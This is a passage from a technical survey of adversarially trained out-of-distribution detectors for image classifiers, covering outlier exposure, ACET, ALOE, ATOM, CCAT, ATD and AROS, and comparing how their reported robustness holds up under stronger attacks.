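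Part of the gain also comes from adversarial weight perturbation, a separate technique that trains the network to tolerate small changes in its weights. With a different augmentation, EV-AT had an accuracy of 71.5 per cent and an AUGRC of 6.67, averaged over clean and attacked images. Without weight perturbation, its accuracy fell to 68.5 per cent and its AUGRC worsened to 8.21. Ordinary adversarial training, also without weight perturbation, had 67.8 per cent and 7.93. Aiming the training attack at the evidence made little difference, and attacking the ordinary classification loss instead gave a slightly better AUGRC of 6.38.

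Mistakes were easier to recognise under attack than on clean images, which suggests that the attack was not testing uncertainty. AutoAttack normally returns the original image when it cannot change the label, so the correct answers probably came from untouched images. None of the reported attacks tried to raise the model's confidence in its mistakes, and none of the inputs were OOD. Kopetzki and colleagues defeated other Dirichlet models by directly attacking their uncertainty on images of house numbers, but EV-AT has not been tested against such an attack.

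### Do the results conflict?

Whether an attack gets past a filter depends on how far the attacker can move an unfamiliar input's score and how far that score starts below those of familiar inputs. Ledda and colleagues' span measures the first distance, but on familiar images. Krumpl and colleagues' AUROC reflects the second, without an attacker. Adversarial training shrinks both distances, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

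Ledda and colleagues tested six models on unfamiliar images, and the results show how the two distances combine. On digits, the Gowal model's AUROC fell by only 0.03 under attack, but it started at 0.78.

The claim that no special defence is needed is therefore too strong. Ordinary adversarial training makes false confidence harder to produce. On photographs of new objects, most of the six models kept an AUROC of about 0.65, where an undefended model's might have fallen almost to zero. But a filter at that level still ranks about a third of the attacker's images above a typical familiar one. Larger training budgets may not close the gap, because they also make unaltered OOD images harder to recognise.

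## How is a confidence estimator trained adversarially?

Ordinary adversarial training leaves out unfamiliar images. To cover them, developers can add a second set of inputs, the training out-distribution, and penalise the model for being confident on them. These inputs are noise or unrelated images. Developers can also attack them at every training step, as ordinary adversarial training does with labelled images.

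### Penalising confidence on outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors on a large auxiliary set of outliers so that they would also detect kinds of outlier absent from training. For a classifier with K classes, outlier exposure solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}_{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(z)\Big]$$

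The first term is the usual classification loss. The second term, weighted by λ, is smallest when the model gives every class a probability of 1/K on the outlier z.

The probabilities that minimise this loss at an input x depend on how common x is in each set. Let $d_{in}$ and $d_{out}$ be the densities of the familiar data and the outliers, and let $P(k|x)$ be the true chance that a familiar x belongs to class k. Then the best prediction is

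$$p_k(x) = \frac{d_{in}(x)\,P(k|x) + \lambda\, d_{out}(x)/K}{d_{in}(x) + \lambda\, d_{out}(x)}$$

An image that occurs only in the familiar data keeps its full confidence, and one that occurs only among the outliers gets 1/K for each of the K classes. If an image is equally common in both, with ten classes and λ = 1, its correct class gets 0.55. Where both densities are zero, the loss does not constrain the confidence, which depends on how the network extrapolates, so an attacker can search there for images that get false high confidence.

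Hein and colleagues proposed a similar method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), at about the same time. They used noise as the outliers because noise requires no assumptions about which unfamiliar images the model will receive. Half of their noise images are training images with the pixels shuffled, and half are uniform random noise. They blur both kinds, which gives neighbouring pixels similar values, as in real images, and then stretch the contrast back to the full range. Their penalty is the logarithm of the highest class probability, which is also lowest when all classes are equally probable.

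Neither method withstands an attack. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure on six sets of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the classifier accepted 3.7 per cent of the unaltered unfamiliar images and 99.9 per cent of the attacked ones.

### Attacking the outliers

Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), also from Hein and colleagues, replaces each noise image by the most confident image that an attack can find near it:

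$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}_{out}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_k\ \log p_k(z+\delta)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the overconfidence attack that Zeng and colleagues later used on images of house numbers. One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and an equal number of new noise images (λ = 1).
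2. Alter each noise image with 40 steps of PGD, each changing a pixel value by 0.0075, to raise the model's highest class probability. The budget is 0.3, which a pixel can just reach if all 40 steps go the same way.
3. Compute the classification loss on the labelled images and the confidence penalty on the altered noise.
4. Add the two, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
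5. Discard the altered noise, because the next step needs attacks on the updated model.

Suppose the model gives a noise image a confidence of 0.15, and the attack raises it to 0.98. Without the attack, the penalty is log 0.15, or −1.90, which is close to its minimum of log 0.1, or −2.30, so CEDA has little to correct on this image. With the attack, the penalty is log 0.98, or −0.02, so the update pushes strongly to lower the high confidence near the image.

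The attack makes training take much more computation. Each noise image needs 40 passes through the network for the attack and one for the update. The average over the whole batch is 21 passes per image, compared with one for CEDA.

A budget of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 brightness steps, enough to visibly change a photograph. Hein and colleagues could use a budget this large because changing noise by this amount almost never turns it into a real image of one of the classes. If it did, the penalty would conflict with the correct label.

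### What ACET improved

The table shows the AUROC of CIFAR-10 classifiers on several kinds of unfamiliar image. Hein and colleagues attacked only the noise in the second row, using 200 steps instead of the 40 they used in training.

| Unfamiliar images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attacked noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
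| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |

CEDA separated ordinary noise from photographs perfectly, but on attacked noise it did no better than normal training, with an average confidence of 0.985. ACET lowered that average to 0.112 without reducing accuracy. The test error was 8.9 per cent with normal training and 8.4 per cent with ACET. The difference between CEDA and ACET was just as large on SVHN and CIFAR-100. On MNIST, however, the simpler CEDA was enough, scoring 0.998 at detecting attacked noise.

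Neither method helped with photographs that resemble the training data. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 0.764 with both normal training and ACET. Random noise almost never produces an image close to a real photograph, so training on noise does not change the best prediction for real photographs. The improvement on images of house numbers must come from generalisation, and it did not extend to images of classrooms.

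Hein and colleagues also repeated the test on ACET models, multiplying uniform noise by a growing factor. The models still became confident when the factor was large enough, as the ReLU theorem implies. With ACET, the median factor needed for a confidence of 0.999 rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN, and from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

After pixel values were clipped to the valid range, 50.2 per cent of these images had confidence above 0.95 on SVHN, compared with 3.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and none on MNIST or CIFAR-100. At the median SVHN factor of 49.8, clipping sets about 98 per cent of the pixel values to the maximum. The resulting images are nearly white and look nothing like the blurred noise used in training, and the low confidence learned on that noise often did not extend to them.

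### Attacking familiar images as well

ACET leaves the familiar images unattacked, so an attacker may still change their labels or lower the model's confidence in them. Two later methods attack both kinds of input:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{in}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon_{in}} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}_{out}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon_{out}} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\log p_k(z+\delta)\Big]$$

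One method is ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. An attacker could make a mailbox pass as a stop sign, or alter a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the car does not stop.

The ALOE experiments used an attack budget of 1/255, a single brightness step, in both training and testing, and attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC under attack was 0.25 for outlier exposure and 0.67 for ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial training with unattacked outliers reached 0.78, and ALOE, which also attacks the outliers, reached 0.91. ALOE's classification accuracy was 93.9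 per cent, against 94.1 per cent for normal training.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.91 can still filter poorly. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the ALOE model accepted 54 per cent of the attacked unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-100, it accepted 92 per cent of them and its AUROC was 0.61. The small perturbation budget is another weakness. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) later found that most such defences do worse than guessing when the budget is 8/255.

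*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) presents a version called RATIO, which uses the same objective but limits the Euclidean length of the change to 1 for outliers and to 0.25 or 0.5 for familiar images. The table compares methods on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack is measured with changes of length up to 0.5 to familiar images, and AUROC under attack with changes of length up to 1 to unfamiliar ones.

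| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy, attacked | AUROC | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary adversarial training (0.25) | 94.0% | 65.0% | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary adversarial training (0.5) | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| RATIO (0.25) | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.95 | 0.84 |

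Protecting confidence on outliers and protecting labels on familiar images helped each other in these experiments. ACET attacked only outliers in training, yet it classified 52 per cent of attacked familiar images correctly. RATIO also classified attacked images better than ordinary adversarial training with the same budget. Augustin and colleagues suggest that outliers act as extra training data, because features that should not affect confidence on an outlier should not affect a familiar image's label either.

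### Unstable training and underconfidence

ACET's inner attack has to succeed for the training to work. When Augustin and colleagues trained ACET on CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images as outliers, 20 attack steps were often too few to find the confident images near an outlier, and the model gradually became less robust. They raised the number to 40 during training, but a ResNet-50's average confidence on familiar test images still ended up near 0.1, the lowest possible with ten classes. A smaller network trained successfully on CIFAR-10, but they found no working ACET model for CIFAR-100. RATIO trained without these problems, apparently because attacking the familiar images stabilised it.

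All the methods trained on outliers were underconfident on CIFAR-10. On held-out images, the calibration error was 4.8 per cent with normal training, 14.1 per cent with outlier exposure, 26.1 per cent with RATIO and 31.5 per cent with ACET. The underconfidence follows from the formula for the best prediction, which gives lower confidence wherever the outliers overlap with the training data. The outliers came from Tiny Images, which contains many pictures like those in CIFAR-10. On SVHN, where the outliers look nothing like house numbers, RATIO's error was only 1.2 per cent.

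Augustin and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling, dividing RATIO's logits by 0.43 to raise its confidence. This brought the calibration error on the test images to 2.7 per cent. Rescaling also makes the model more confident on unfamiliar images, but its average confidence on unaltered ones was only 0.34, compared with 0.62 for a normally trained model that was also rescaled.

### Choosing the outliers

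Most pictures in a large collection are easy to tell apart from the training data, and training on them changes little. ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining) therefore selects the harder ones as outliers. It also trains the model to assign outliers to an extra class, K + 1, instead of giving equal probabilities to the existing K classes. The probability of class K + 1 is the outlier score.

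Before each pass through the training data, the CIFAR-10 version of ATOM draws 400,000 random pictures from Tiny Images and sorts them by the current model's outlier score. It skips the 50,000 with the lowest scores, which may be near-duplicates of training images. It then trains on the next 100,000, adversarially perturbing half of the pictures in each batch.

With this selection, the model accepted 21 per cent of attacked unfamiliar images at the usual threshold, compared with 44 per cent when Chen and colleagues chose the outliers at random. A model trained on selected outliers without adversarial training accepted 99.9 per cent, so selection cannot replace adversarial training. The table shows the share accepted under attack for different numbers of the most familiar-looking pictures skipped. Every version trained on the same number of outliers.

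| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip none | 37% | 68% | 7% |
| Skip one eighth | 21% | 35% | 40% |
| Skip one quarter | 25% | 40% | 52% |
| Skip half | 22% | 39% | 60% |
| Skip three quarters | 22% | 63% | 66% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to informative outliers near the boundary of the familiar data. The SVHN results support this, since the outliers hardest to tell from house numbers worked best by far. On CIFAR-10, much of the benefit seems to come instead from removing near-duplicates of the training data, which teach the model to reject that data. The easiest quarter of the outlier pictures protected the model about as well as the harder ones, and only the versions that included the most familiar-looking eighth did clearly worse.

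The theoretical argument covers a much simpler case, in which familiar data follow a bell-shaped distribution in $d$ dimensions and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. Selected outliers reduce the number of familiar examples needed to place the ball accurately. In one setting, that number grows as $d^{1/2}$ instead of $d^{3/4}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this would be about 55 examples instead of 413, ignoring constants and logarithms.

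### Lowering the target as the perturbation grows

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) describes a method, CCAT, that uses no outliers and trains a model to become less confident as an image moves away from the original. Ordinary adversarial training requires high confidence everywhere within the perturbation budget but sets no requirement beyond it, so a slightly larger change than those in training can produce a confident mistake. CCAT is intended to keep confidence low for these larger changes too.

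For a familiar image x with label y, CCAT searches within the budget for the change δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability. The altered image then gets the target

$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\,e_y + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty/\epsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here $e_y$ gives all the probability to the correct class, and ρ sets how fast that class's target probability falls as the change to the image grows. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the correct class has a target of 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 for a change of a tenth of the budget, and 0.10 for a change of half the budget, where the target distribution is almost uniform. Half of each batch consists of unaltered images with their ordinary labels.

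The rejection threshold accepts 99 per cent of the unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. Stutz and colleagues tested the models with attacks that directly maximise confidence. They used seven attacks for each way of measuring the change, with up to 5,000 steps. They report that CCAT, though trained on only one kind of change, resisted larger changes and other kinds better than ordinary adversarial training. It also resisted images optimised for high confidence from a starting point far from the data, which is the closest of their tests to false confidence on OOD inputs.

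Stutz and colleagues also prove that ordinary adversarial training and CCAT can differ in accuracy. When two inputs of different classes lie exactly epsilon apart, ordinary adversarial training trains the model to give both labels at both points, so it must get one point wrong. CCAT trains the model to give the correct label at each point and only to be uncertain about the other point's label, so it can get both right. If the points are equally common, the CCAT model's best confidence at each is 0.75, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would reject both.

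### Adversarial prior networks

With a Dirichlet model, training can lower the amount of evidence for an attacked image without changing the predicted class. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, do this with prior networks, the type of Dirichlet model that trains on unrelated images as well as familiar ones. They first change how the training compares the model's distribution with its target. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, gives different results in its two directions:

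$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\text{target})\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Dir}(\text{model})\big]\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\text{model})\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Dir}(\text{target})\big]$$

The direction of the KL divergence matters when a familiar image is ambiguous. Suppose a blurred picture shows a cat half the time and a dog the other half, with target parameters of (101, 1) for cats and (1, 101) for dogs. Reverse KL is smallest at their average, (51, 51), which represents an even split with plenty of evidence. Forward KL is smallest at about (0.21, 0.21), below the flat (1, 1) that represents no evidence, so the model would treat an ambiguous but familiar image as an unfamiliar one.

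Malinin and Gales report that reverse KL improved OOD detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also let them set a separate target for attacked familiar images, which favours the correct class but with more uncertainty than the target for an unaltered image. In the example, an attacked cat might have the target (11, 1) instead of (101, 1). The aim is for the model to usually classify an attacked image correctly while also signalling that something is wrong with the image.

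### The design choices compared

| Method | Inputs attacked in training | Target for attacked inputs | Training out-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDA | None | – | Blurred noise |
| Outlier exposure | None | – | Large set of real images |
| ACET | Outliers | Equal probabilities | Blurred noise |
| ALOE, RATIO | Both | Correct label for familiar images, equal probabilities for outliers | Mostly Tiny Images |
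| ATOM | Outliers | Extra class | Selected web images |
| CCAT | Familiar images | Between the correct label and equal probabilities | None |
| Adversarial prior networks | Familiar images | Correct label with less evidence | Unrelated images |

The methods differ most in how they treat attacked familiar images. ALOE trains the model to stay confident in the correct label, while CCAT trains it to lose that confidence once the change is large enough. CCAT suits a system that can safely reject inputs, such as one that passes doubtful letters to a postal worker. But it helps an attacker who wants the input rejected, because a small change to a stop sign is supposed to lower the model's confidence. Malinin and Gales's training target is a compromise, but it works only if the operator can act on a correct answer that comes with a warning.

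For outliers, the training target seems to matter less than the choice of images. Hein and colleagues attacked only noise when testing ACET on OOD inputs. When Augustin and colleagues trained it on Tiny Images, the CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 0.70 on attacked CIFAR-100 photographs, compared with 0.03 for outlier exposure. Training on real images extended the protection to pictures that resemble the training data, but against much smaller perturbations. These were limited to a Euclidean length of 1, which changes each value by only 0.018 if spread evenly, whereas Hein and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 for noise.

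RATIO's SVHN classifier was trained with web images as its out-distribution. It separated house numbers from attacked photographs with an AUROC of 0.998, but its AUROC against attacked blurred noise was only 0.86. The noise is simpler than the photographs and looks less like a house number to a person, but the training out-distribution did not include it.

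## Do adversarially trained estimators withstand stronger attacks?

Most of the evidence that ACET, ATOM and ALOE work comes from the researchers who proposed them, who also chose the attacks. When other groups tested these methods with stronger attacks, much of the protection disappeared.

A detector's AUROC under a given attack is only an upper limit on its AUROC under the best possible attack. If an attack lowers the AUROC to 0.04, the detector is weak, but if the AUROC stays at 0.90, the detector may be robust or the attack may have missed the images that would have fooled it.

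### Why a weak attack makes a defence look strong

PGD can easily miss those images when it attacks these defences. They train a model to give the same low confidence everywhere around an outlier, which flattens the confidence there and leaves PGD little gradient to follow. In a ReLU network the gradient can be exactly zero, because a unit that is off throughout a neighbourhood outputs zero for every image in it.

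Suppose an estimator's confidence depends on a single pixel, whose value is 0.400. The confidence is exactly 0.10 for every pixel value up to 0.405, then climbs steeply to 0.95 at 0.410. An attacker who can change the pixel by up to 0.01 can reach 0.410, so the true worst-case confidence is 0.95. PGD starting at 0.400 finds a gradient of zero and stays there, so the confidence remains 0.10 however many steps it takes. An attack that starts from a random value between 0.390 and 0.410 has a one in four chance of landing on the slope, where it can follow the gradient to the top. With three random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58 per cent.

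Training can create such hidden peaks because ACET penalises only the confident images that its own attack finds. Training can therefore lower the loss by flattening confidence near the point where that attack starts, even if confidence remains high elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, put together a set of attacks for flat scores. On the small CIFAR images they ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, for 500 steps from each of five random starts. They also ran a 200-step PGD with momentum, which halves its step whenever confidence fails to rise and otherwise lengthens it by a tenth. This second attack had seven starting points:

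- a decontrasted copy of the image, with every pixel moved as far towards mid-grey as the budget allows
- three random points within the budget
- three copies of the image with extremely faint noise

Finally, they used Square Attack, the random search over square patches, with 5,000 queries per image. It needs no gradient, so a flat region cannot stop it the way it can stop a gradient-based attack. Every attack optimised the score the detector uses. For each image, they kept the highest confidence any attack found.

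Meinke and colleagues could check the strength of their attacks only on their own detector, ProoD, which has a proven lower limit on its AUROC. The attacks brought ProoD's AUROC to within 1.4 percentage points of that limit on every test set in the main comparison. ACET and ATOM have no such limit, and Meinke and colleagues think a more sophisticated attack could likely lower the scores of these two detectors further.

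### ACET and ATOM under the new attacks

Chen and colleagues, who proposed ATOM, had published trained ATOM and ACET models. These were far less robust than Chen and colleagues had reported, so Meinke and colleagues also retrained both methods with the original code. They used OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the training out-distribution because Tiny Images had been withdrawn by its creators over offensive labels. The table shows AUROCs for CIFAR-10 classifiers when the attack could change each value of an unfamiliar image by up to 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness steps.

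| Model | CIFAR-100, no attack | Attacked | House numbers, no attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.911 | 0.009 | 0.973 | 0.000 |
| ACET, retrained | 0.860 | 0.040 | 0.993 | 0.046 |
| ATOM, retrained | 0.783 | 0.217 | 0.944 | 0.241 |
| ACET, published copy | 0.912 | 0.805 | 0.953 | 0.876 |
| ATOM, published copy | 0.937 | 0.144 | 0.996 | 0.086 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.827 | 0.753 | 0.900 | 0.840 |

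The retrained ATOM accepted 98.8 per cent of the attacked CIFAR-100 images when the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. Chen and colleagues had reported that their own model accepted an average of 21 per cent of attacked images across six other sets.

Meinke and colleagues write that the published copies did even worse than the retrained ones. The table shows this for ATOM, and for both methods when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar, where each published copy scored 0.002. The published ACET copy for CIFAR-10 is an exception, with an AUROC of 0.805 under attack. Chen and colleagues had trained it on Tiny Images with a budget of 8/255, about three times the budget in this test. Those choices cannot fully explain its score, because the published ACET copy for CIFAR-100 shared them and failed completely.

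The more likely reason is that the training itself is unreliable. Meinke and colleagues found that both methods sometimes produced almost no robustness, and Augustin and colleagues had already had trouble training models with ACET. One retrained ATOM model, for CIFAR-100, reached AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.81 on attacked images, but it classified only 68 per cent of familiar images correctly, compared with 77 per cent for a normally trained model.

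Robustness also varied widely between test sets. On attacked images, the retrained ATOM for CIFAR-10 scored 0.984 for one set of shrunken scene photographs, 0.121 for crops from the same source, and 0.223 for test images from OpenImages, the collection it had trained on. Testing only on the shrunken photographs would have made the defence look nearly perfect.

The network in the last row of the table lost far less than ATOM or the retrained ACET, although it was not designed to protect confidence. It comes from RobustBench and had ordinary adversarial training, with no unfamiliar images. However, its accuracy is 87 per cent, compared with 93 to 95 per cent for most of the others, and its scores on unaltered images are lower. The result is also for a small attack budget. In Ledda and colleagues' tests, a model from the same research group fell from 0.83 to 0.68 on new objects at 8/255. At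 that budget, the retrained ACET and ATOM models scored 0.011 and 0.013 on CIFAR-100 photographs.

### Attacks on familiar and unfamiliar images together

Azizmalayeri and colleagues used the larger budget for both training and attacks. They argue that a detector should withstand changes of 8/255 because a viewer still sees the same content in the image. They averaged their results over eight unfamiliar datasets, from handwritten digits to birds and flowers, and attacked the familiar images, the unfamiliar ones or both. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The first five detectors use softmax confidence.

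| Detector | No attack | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| HAT | 0.770 | 0.560 | 0.548 | 0.325 |
| OSAD | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.407 | 0.154 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

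Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is a variant of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy than the ordinary version. Open-set adversarial defence (OSAD) adds layers that remove noise from the features and trains the network to reconstruct the clean image from an attacked one.

The last column is a much harder test than the others because both familiar and unfamiliar images are attacked. Suppose a familiar image scores 0.9, an unfamiliar one scores 0.5, and an attack can move either score by 0.3. If only the unfamiliar image is attacked, its score rises to 0.8 and the familiar image still ranks higher. If both are attacked, the familiar image falls to 0.6 and the unfamiliar one rises to 0.8, so the order reverses. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that attacking one group at a time is more realistic. Someone trying to get an unfamiliar image past a filter can rarely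 alter other people's images too, so the column for attacks on unfamiliar images matters most for false confidence.

ALOE scored 0.538 in that column, only slightly better than guessing. The original ALOE paper reported 0.91 with both kinds of image under attack, but with an attack budget of 1/255. HAT did about as well as ALOE without training on any unfamiliar images.

ATOM's 0.447 probably overstates its robustness. It was measured under PGD with 100 steps from a single random start, an attack that can fail when the score is flat. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ATOM had an AUROC of 0.728 under the same attack. Meinke and colleagues' attacks used a third of the budget and reduced the AUROC of the published ATOM model for CIFAR-100 to 0.15 or less on each of their four main test sets. The test sets differ, but a gap this large suggests that the PGD attack missed many of the images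 that fool the model.

The OSAD results show that attacking only the classifier's label can miss almost all of a detector's weakness. OSAD's creators attacked the label and measured how well the detector still worked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated this on familiar images, using OSAD with OpenMax, a score that recalibrates the class outputs to allow for unknown classes. The label attack cut classification accuracy to 42 per cent but left the detector's AUROC at 0.813, close to its 0.827 without an attack. When they attacked the detection score directly, the AUROC dropped to 0.544, while accuracy stayed at 78 per cent. Galil and El-Yaniv's results on SelectiveNet show that the direct attack is not always the strongest, so a careful evaluation tries both.

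### A separate discriminator

Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), uses a separate network that only classifies inputs as familiar or unfamiliar. It builds on OpenGAN, the detector trained partly on generated images, but generates features instead of whole images because features have far fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate.

The features f come from a HAT classifier without its last layer. A generator G turns random numbers u into fake features, and the discriminator q outputs the probability that its input is familiar. The two networks train against each other:

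$$\min_G\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{in}}\Big[\log\min_{\delta} q(f(x+\delta))\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{out}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta} q(f(z+\delta))\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\log\big(1-q(G(u))\big)\Big]$$

The first term uses attacks that make familiar images look unfamiliar, and the second uses attacks that make real outliers, here photographs of food, look familiar. The third term covers the fake features, which the training does not attack. The generator is already trained to fool the discriminator, so its changing output provides adversarial examples, and attacking the fake features too made the results worse. The constant α, set to 0.5, balances real and fake outliers.

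Much of the protection comes from the HAT features. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.147 on attacked unfamiliar images when they took the features from a normally trained network instead. With HAT features but no adversarial training of the discriminator, the AUROC was 0.720, and the full method reached 0.862.

The evaluation of ATD used 100 attack steps, compared with 10 for most of its competitors. The AUROC stopped falling after about 50 steps, but this is weak evidence of robustness because extra steps also have no effect when the gradient is zero. Two other checks are more convincing. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks including the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered the AUROC only from 0.862 to 0.861. ATD also had AUROCs of at least 0.914 on unfamiliar images crafted to fool seven other detectors.

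However, ATD scored well below its average on CIFAR-100 photographs, the unfamiliar set most like the training data. When only the unfamiliar images were attacked, it scored 0.641 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.985 on flowers and 0.977 on digits. Its CIFAR-100 score was 0.380 when both familiar and unfamiliar images were attacked. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar set and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one, ATD's AUROC was only 0.575 before any attack and 0.322 when the unfamiliar images were attacked.

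### Features that return to a stable point

The best reported results on this harder task come from AROS, which Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) describe in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. AROS also starts with features from an adversarially trained classifier, but it needs no outlier images. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and draws fake outliers from where its density is very low.

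The features then pass through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that moves its input z continuously according to a learned rule, $dz/dt = h(z)$. A point where h is zero is called an equilibrium, because an input placed there does not move. An equilibrium is stable if nearby points remain close to it, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it over time. AROS needs asymptotic stability. For example, in one dimension, the rule $dz/dt = -4(z - z^*)$ pulls every point towards $z^*$. If an attack displaces a feature from $z^*$ by 0.50, the displacement shrinks to about 0.01 after one unit of time.

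In more dimensions, small displacements die out if every eigenvalue of the matrix of slopes of h has a negative real part. Computing eigenvalues at every training step would be slow, so AROS uses a simpler condition that guarantees this. Each diagonal entry must be negative, and its absolute value must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. For example, the matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (1, −2) meets the condition, and its eigenvalues are about −3.6 and −1.4. Extra terms in the training loss push the network toward meeting the condition at both familiar features and fake unfamiliar ones. A last layer with perpendicular weights keeps the two groups of equilibria apart and outputs the probability that the input is unfamiliar.

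Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both familiar images (CIFAR-10) and unfamiliar ones (CIFAR-100) with a budget of 8/255, running PGD for 1,000 steps from ten random starts. The attack lowered AROS's AUROC from 0.882 to 0.801. Under the same attack, ATOM scored 0.016, ALOE 0.161 and ATD 0.371, which is close to the 0.380 in ATD's own paper. AutoAttack lowered AROS's score to 0.789, and the newer Adaptive AutoAttack lowered it to 0.764. When CIFAR-100 was familiar and CIFAR-10 unfamiliar, PGD lowered AROS's score from 0.743 to 0.670.

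These attacks were adaptive in the important sense that they optimised the detector's own output. But Adaptive AutoAttack is a general-purpose method that adapts its search to the model under test. Its name does not mean that anyone designed it to exploit AROS.

The stability theorem gives only a limited guarantee against stronger attacks. It covers small displacements of the features near an equilibrium, but the attack budget limits changes to the pixels, and changes within that budget may move the features a long way. If an attack pushes a feature past the line that divides the two groups, the same dynamics carry it towards the wrong equilibrium. The training terms also only encourage the theorem's condition at the training points, and do not enforce it for new images.

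When Mirzaei and Mathis kept the adversarially trained features but replaced the stability terms with an ordinary classification loss, the AUROC under attack was only 0.176. With the stability terms it was 0.801, although the attacker could shift the underlying features just as far. The dynamics may undo those shifts, but the attack may also have been weakened, because a layer that shrinks displacements also shrinks the gradient that PGD follows. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient weakens the attack only when rounding errors corrupt that sign, which can happen if the contraction is strong enough. Images crafted against the version without the stability terms could be run through the full version to test this. If they fooled the full version, that would show the original attack had missed adversarial images that exist.

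### Newer defences and attacks that miss the score

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports even higher figures. Its method, SaGD, maps images onto two curved spaces, the surface of a sphere and a hyperbolic space, which suits data with a branching structure. It trains on attacked familiar images and uses no outliers. Adversarial training tends to make the loss change abruptly as the weights change. To favour weights where the loss is less sensitive to small changes, SaGD moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The detection score is the distance from an image's features to those of one of its nearest neighbours in the training set.

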